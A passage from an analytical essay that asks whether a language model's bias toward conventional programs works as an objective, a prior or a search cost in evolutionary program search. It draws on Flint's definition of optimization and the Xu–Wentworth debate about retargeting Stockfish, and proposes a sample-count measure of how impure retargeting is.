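The evidence on whether the bias makes a search give up score is mixed. A search can end with a worse program because it never wrote the better one, or because it wrote the better one and passed it over. Only the second is clearly a trade, and a search that returns the highest-scoring program it has seen can't make that trade at the end of a run. Most of the evidence concerns programs that the model didn't write. For example, a theorem in the prompt helped AlphaEvolve improve a bound. The model could use the idea but hadn't proposed it, which doesn't mean it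 preferred something else. The searches by van Stein and colleagues come closer to a trade, because their route-planning programs grew even though simpler ones tended to score better.

Those searches are also the best evidence on whether the bias persists when the evaluator changes. The code grew on bin packing too, where complexity helped. If the growth came from the models' tendency to write longer code, that tendency survived a change of evaluator. But bloat could also explain the growth, and a new task normally changes the task description in the prompt as well as the evaluator. Twist and colleagues found that models favor certain libraries for many purposes, but no evaluator was selecting against that habit.

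Gurkan and colleagues didn't test recovery, because they never disturbed a chain partway through. But the model receives only the current program and fixed instructions, so if someone replaced the program by hand at step 150, the chain would behave like a new one started from the replacement. Recovery in these chains therefore means reaching the same programs from different starting points, and Gurkan and colleagues didn't compare where their chains ended.

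Peitek and colleagues' refactoring chains also have no memory, and one feature in them does pass the test. Files that started with inline comments and files that started without them ended with about the same small number, so if someone deleted every inline comment partway through, a few would probably return. That result depends on a prompt that asked for readability. It also doesn't apply to a complete search, where a deleted feature can return because an older program in the database still contains it, even if the model has no preference for it.

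### A neutral chain under Flint's definition

By the definition in *The ground of optimization*, an optimizing system moves from a broad range of starting points into a small target set, despite perturbations. It doesn't need an evaluator, and a ball in a valley qualifies. It doesn't even need a written objective. Suppose a program repeats the line

y ← y · (1.5 − x·y²/2)

With x = 4 and a starting value of 0.3, y becomes 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and then 0.500, which is 1/√4. The program finds the value that minimizes an error without calculating that error.

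A neutral chain might work the same way, with the programs it keeps returning to as the target set. Within a single chain of model edits, that set is usually small.

It is less clear whether the basin is broad. Flint allows for several targets, as in a valley with more than one low point. But if each starting program had its own attractor nearby, there would be almost as many targets as starting points, and the target set wouldn't be small. Three starting programs are too few to tell. Some chains also left one attractor and settled in another without outside disturbance, which suggests that those attractors are weak. The chains therefore resemble an optimizing system, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are one.

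We could infer little about goals even from a clear result, because a rolling ball also meets the definition. Flint contrasts it with a stricter definition by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which optimization produces outcomes that rank high in an agent's preferences and would rarely arise spontaneously. To apply Yudkowsky's definition to a neutral chain, we need a ranking that doesn't come from the chain's own results. If we ranked programs by how often the chain visits them, the chain would do well by construction, and so would the die. We could instead rank programs by readability or by frequency in the training data, but Gurkan and colleagues measured neither.

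A few words of instruction, such as Peitek and colleagues' emphasis on comments, were enough to change the target of a chain. The bias therefore acts as a fixed objective only if the user keeps the prompt unchanged as well as the model.

### The bias as an objective

The best argument for calling the bias an objective is that it trades against score. In the tilted-distribution model, a search with the mutator p and the evaluator f at a given strength β returns programs with exactly the same probabilities as a search with a perfectly even mutator and the evaluator

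f(y) + (1/β) · log p(y)

In the two-design example, the model writes the conventional design A with probability 0.02 and the unusual design B with probability 0.00001. At β = 50, this has the same effect as a bonus of 0.152 for A, so someone who saw only the results couldn't tell whether the effect came from the model or the evaluator. If a programmer wrote that bonus into the evaluator, everyone would call it part of the objective. It seems arbitrary not to call it that when it comes from the model's weights.

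But the equivalence holds at only one selection strength. Suppose B scores 0.1 higher and the user raises β from 50 to 100. With the bonus written into the evaluator, the odds in favor of A rise from 13:1 to about 180:1, because stronger selection also strengthens the bonus. With the biased mutator, the odds switch to 11:1 in favor of B, because the bias stays the same size as selection gets stronger and is eventually outweighed by the difference in score.

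This reply is weaker in practice than in theory because it depends on users being able to raise β as far as they like. Noisy scores and small budgets limit how strongly a search can select, and a user who can't raise β above 50 receives A either way.

### The bias as a prior

The bias weakens under stronger selection, which is the main reason for calling it a prior, as Korbak and colleagues do for fine-tuning. On this view, a model's tendency to try Dijkstra's algorithm first is an initial estimate of where good programs are likely to be, which the scores can override.

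The guess also has less influence as samples accumulate. With a million samples, B almost certainly appears. Once it has scored higher than A, a search that keeps the best program keeps B, and the mutator does nothing to remove it from the results. Someone with a real preference for A might hide B or argue against it, but as far as these experiments show, the mutator just writes B rarely.

However, a language model's prior is about which text is likely to come next and, after post-training, which responses raters like. Neither is the same as which program will score well under a particular evaluator. Any typicality bias in the raters, for example, has no bearing on whether a program works. If the user changes the evaluator but not the prompt, the model's guesses are still based on the old task.

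The claim about samples also fails for features that the evaluator doesn't score. The search never gets evidence about them, so nothing can override the prior, and it makes no practical difference whether we call the bias a prior or an objective.

### The bias as a search cost

A more modest view is that the bias only makes some searches slower. A language model normally assigns every token a positive probability, so any program within its length limit has some chance of appearing. Given enough samples, the search will find the best program under any evaluator. The evaluator alone would then determine where the search ends up, and the mutator would only affect how long it takes. A slow computer also delays results without having an objective. Samples also get cheaper over time, so a delay that matters today may not matter in a few years.

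This is correct with unlimited samples, but users have finite budgets. At two cents a sample, a 50% chance of finding B costs about $1,400. A design with a probability of one in a trillion would need about 690 billion samples for the same chance, at a cost of $14 billion. Many systems also sample only from the most likely tokens, so some programs have a probability of exactly zero.

Unlike a slow computer, which delays every program by the same factor, a biased mutator delays design B 2,000 times as much as design A. With a deadline, the user may therefore be able to get A but not B.

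Finite budgets also weaken the argument that the bias is an objective. A large enough difference in score can outweigh a preference, but if the mutator never proposes B within the budget, B's score can't affect the outcome. The bias then works more like a restriction on the available choices than a second objective.

"Prior" seems the best general term because it describes how the bias responds to stronger selection, but it understates the bias's effect in two common cases. When nobody scores a feature, the bias influences the result as an objective would. The bias also excludes designs that are too rare to appear within the budget, regardless of their merits.

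### The chess-engine argument

Alignment researchers disagreed about a similar point in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Mark Xu objected that the best optimizers for a fixed amount of computation are hardly retargetable. His later replies from the thread appear in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*.

His example was Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Stockfish combines a search over moves, which could in principle serve any goal, with specialized heuristics that make the search fast but only help with winning. Xu imagined changing its goal to "the max number of pawns you ever have". That goal is trivial because a player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any, but ending the game with as many pawns as possible makes the same point. The search would still run, but Stockfish's methods for recognizing winning moves wouldn't help. Someone would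 also have to recompute its endgame table, which stores the outcome of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Xu thought that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take "an entirely parallel learning process", and that such heuristics might not exist.

The loss could be large, because Xu expects heuristics to multiply the speed of a search rather than add to it. He compared shuffling a list until it happens to be in order with quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm that exploits the structure of the problem. For ten different items, the first method takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons.

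One commenter largely agreed but replied that such specialized systems wouldn't be generally intelligent, and that general systems pose most of the risk. Another argued that a system is general only if its methods carry over to many tasks, so a general system should be fairly retargetable by definition. Xu answered that even a general system is much better at some tasks than others. For example, people can pursue status or build large cubes of iron, but they find pursuing status far easier.

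Wentworth's reply to Shah, that such shortcuts tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, also applies here. He pointed out that a search can generate its own heuristics by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide for any start and finish. His follow-up post, *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, adds that searches often work by solving smaller problems of the same kind. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first look for a route to Sacramento. A search that does this has to keep accepting new goals.

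#### Is a language model more like Stockfish?

Much of a language model's knowledge resembles the straight-line distance. Knowing how to write a valid loop, how to sort a list or which operations are slow helps with almost any programming goal. In ThetaEvolve, a model trained on circle packing also became better at other mathematical problems without further training. Program search has another advantage over Stockfish because its evaluator runs complete programs, so its scores are immediately correct for a new goal. Stockfish has to estimate the value of unfinished games, and its estimates are specific to winning.

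Other knowledge is closer to the endgame table. A memorized algorithm is reliable for the problems it fits and useless for the rest. Zhao and colleagues made small models forget an algorithm, and the models often couldn't recover it without a hint, so general skill didn't reliably make up for the lost knowledge. Wentworth similarly conceded that most people mostly "operate out of cache", though he thinks they have a search process that can take almost any goal.

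A language model is perhaps most like a large collection of specialized engines with some general skill in combining them. This breadth makes it more likely that one of the engines fits a new goal, but the model also needs information about the goal. If the user describes the new goal in the prompt, the model can draw on different knowledge, which Stockfish can't do. If the user changes only the evaluator, the model at first keeps using heuristics for the old goal, much as Stockfish would.

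### A measure of impurity

Retargeting is pure if the effort needed to reach a new goal depends only on how hard the goal is, and impure if it also depends on how familiar the solution is to the mutator. One can measure this by comparing the number of samples needed for a 50% chance of success on two goals that differ only in how familiar their solutions are.

Pairs of equally difficult problems are hard to find, but symmetry can supply some. In the grid language of Gurkan and colleagues, one evaluator could reward an agent for following the wall on its right, and another for following the wall on its left. Swapping left and right turns any solution to one problem into a solution to the other, so the two are equally difficult. From a starting program without left or right turns, a random operator that treats both directions alike would need the same number of samples on average for each problem.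 A language model might need fewer samples for the right-hand problem if its training data contained more right-hand examples.

If a design has probability p per sample, the number of samples for even odds is

n = log 2 / −log(1 − p) ≈ 0.69 / p

rounded up to a whole number. For A this is 35 and for B it is 69,315. The difference is 69,280 samples, but the ratio, about 2,000, is more useful because it hardly depends on the choice of even odds. For a 95% chance of success, the ratio between B and A is also about 2,000. Its logarithm, 7.6, is the same difference in log p that selection has to overcome in the tilted distribution.

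The measure also shows how much a countermeasure helps. The ensemble in this table is the earlier one, in which one of the five models writes B with probability 0.001 and each of the five writes A with probability 0.02. In the last row, a single model writes B with probability 0.001 because the prompt describes B.

| Search | Samples for A | Samples for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed mutator | 6,932 | 6,932 | 1 |
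| Biased mutator, new evaluator only | 35 | 69,315 | 1,980 |
| Ensemble of five models | 35 | 3,333 | 95 |
| Biased mutator, prompt describes B | 35 | 693 | 20 |

The improvement in the last row comes from changing more than the evaluator, so whether retargeting is pure depends on which parts of the system the user counts as the goal. With the same model, a user who counts the prompt as part of the goal gets a much purer search than one who doesn't.

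Impurity also depends on the evaluator. In the earlier case where B takes three changes that each raise the score, the search reaches B in 150 samples on average. If A needs only one such change, the search reaches A in 50, and the ratio of 3 comes entirely from the number of steps. A single impurity figure for a mutator would therefore be misleading without the prompt, the starting program and the way the evaluator rewards partial progress.

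### Purity and performance

An impure mutator can still be the better choice. Suppose a user has a budget of 1,000 samples per goal, and a fraction w of the goals have a solution like A, while the rest have one like B. The biased mutator finds nearly all the solutions like A and 1% of those like B, so it succeeds on about w + 0.01 · (1 − w) of the goals. The even-handed mutator succeeds on 9.5% of both kinds. The biased mutator therefore succeeds on more goals whenever w is above about 9%.

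Most users probably have far more conventional goals than that. A pure mutator whose edits passed tests as rarely as the random edits in Brownlee and colleagues' comparisons could easily do worse than a biased one on nearly every goal a programmer cares about. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't contradict this, because people don't pick their goals evenly from all possible evaluators.

An impure mutator can even be better at the unusual goal. One that wrote A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.0002 would need 4 samples for A and 3,466 for B, a ratio of over 800, but it would still find B in half the samples that the even-handed mutator needs. A more capable model could therefore do better on every goal and still be as impure as before.

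Purity matters most to users who don't know whether their goal has a conventional solution. If a conventional solution A scores 0.8 and an unconventional solution B would score 0.9, a search that never proposes B returns A, and the user can't tell that a better solution was missed. A biased mutator also fails repeatedly on the same kind of goal, unlike a weak but unbiased one, which fails on all kinds. Someone could therefore test the biased mutator on a hundred conventional problems without noticing the bias.

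The bias also matters when searches compete. In the discussion of Stockfish, Daniel Kokotajlo granted that a retargeted AI might pursue human values less efficiently than its original goal, but expected it to do well enough because he didn't foresee intense competition from AIs that hadn't been retargeted. Xu replied that even moderate competition would make the gap important, and that he had in mind a gap much larger than a factor of ten. The same applies to program search on a smaller scale. A user with an unusual goal and no rivals can spend $1,400 for an even chance of finding B, but a company that needs B to keep up with competitors who need only A will pay about 2,000 times as much per success as they do.
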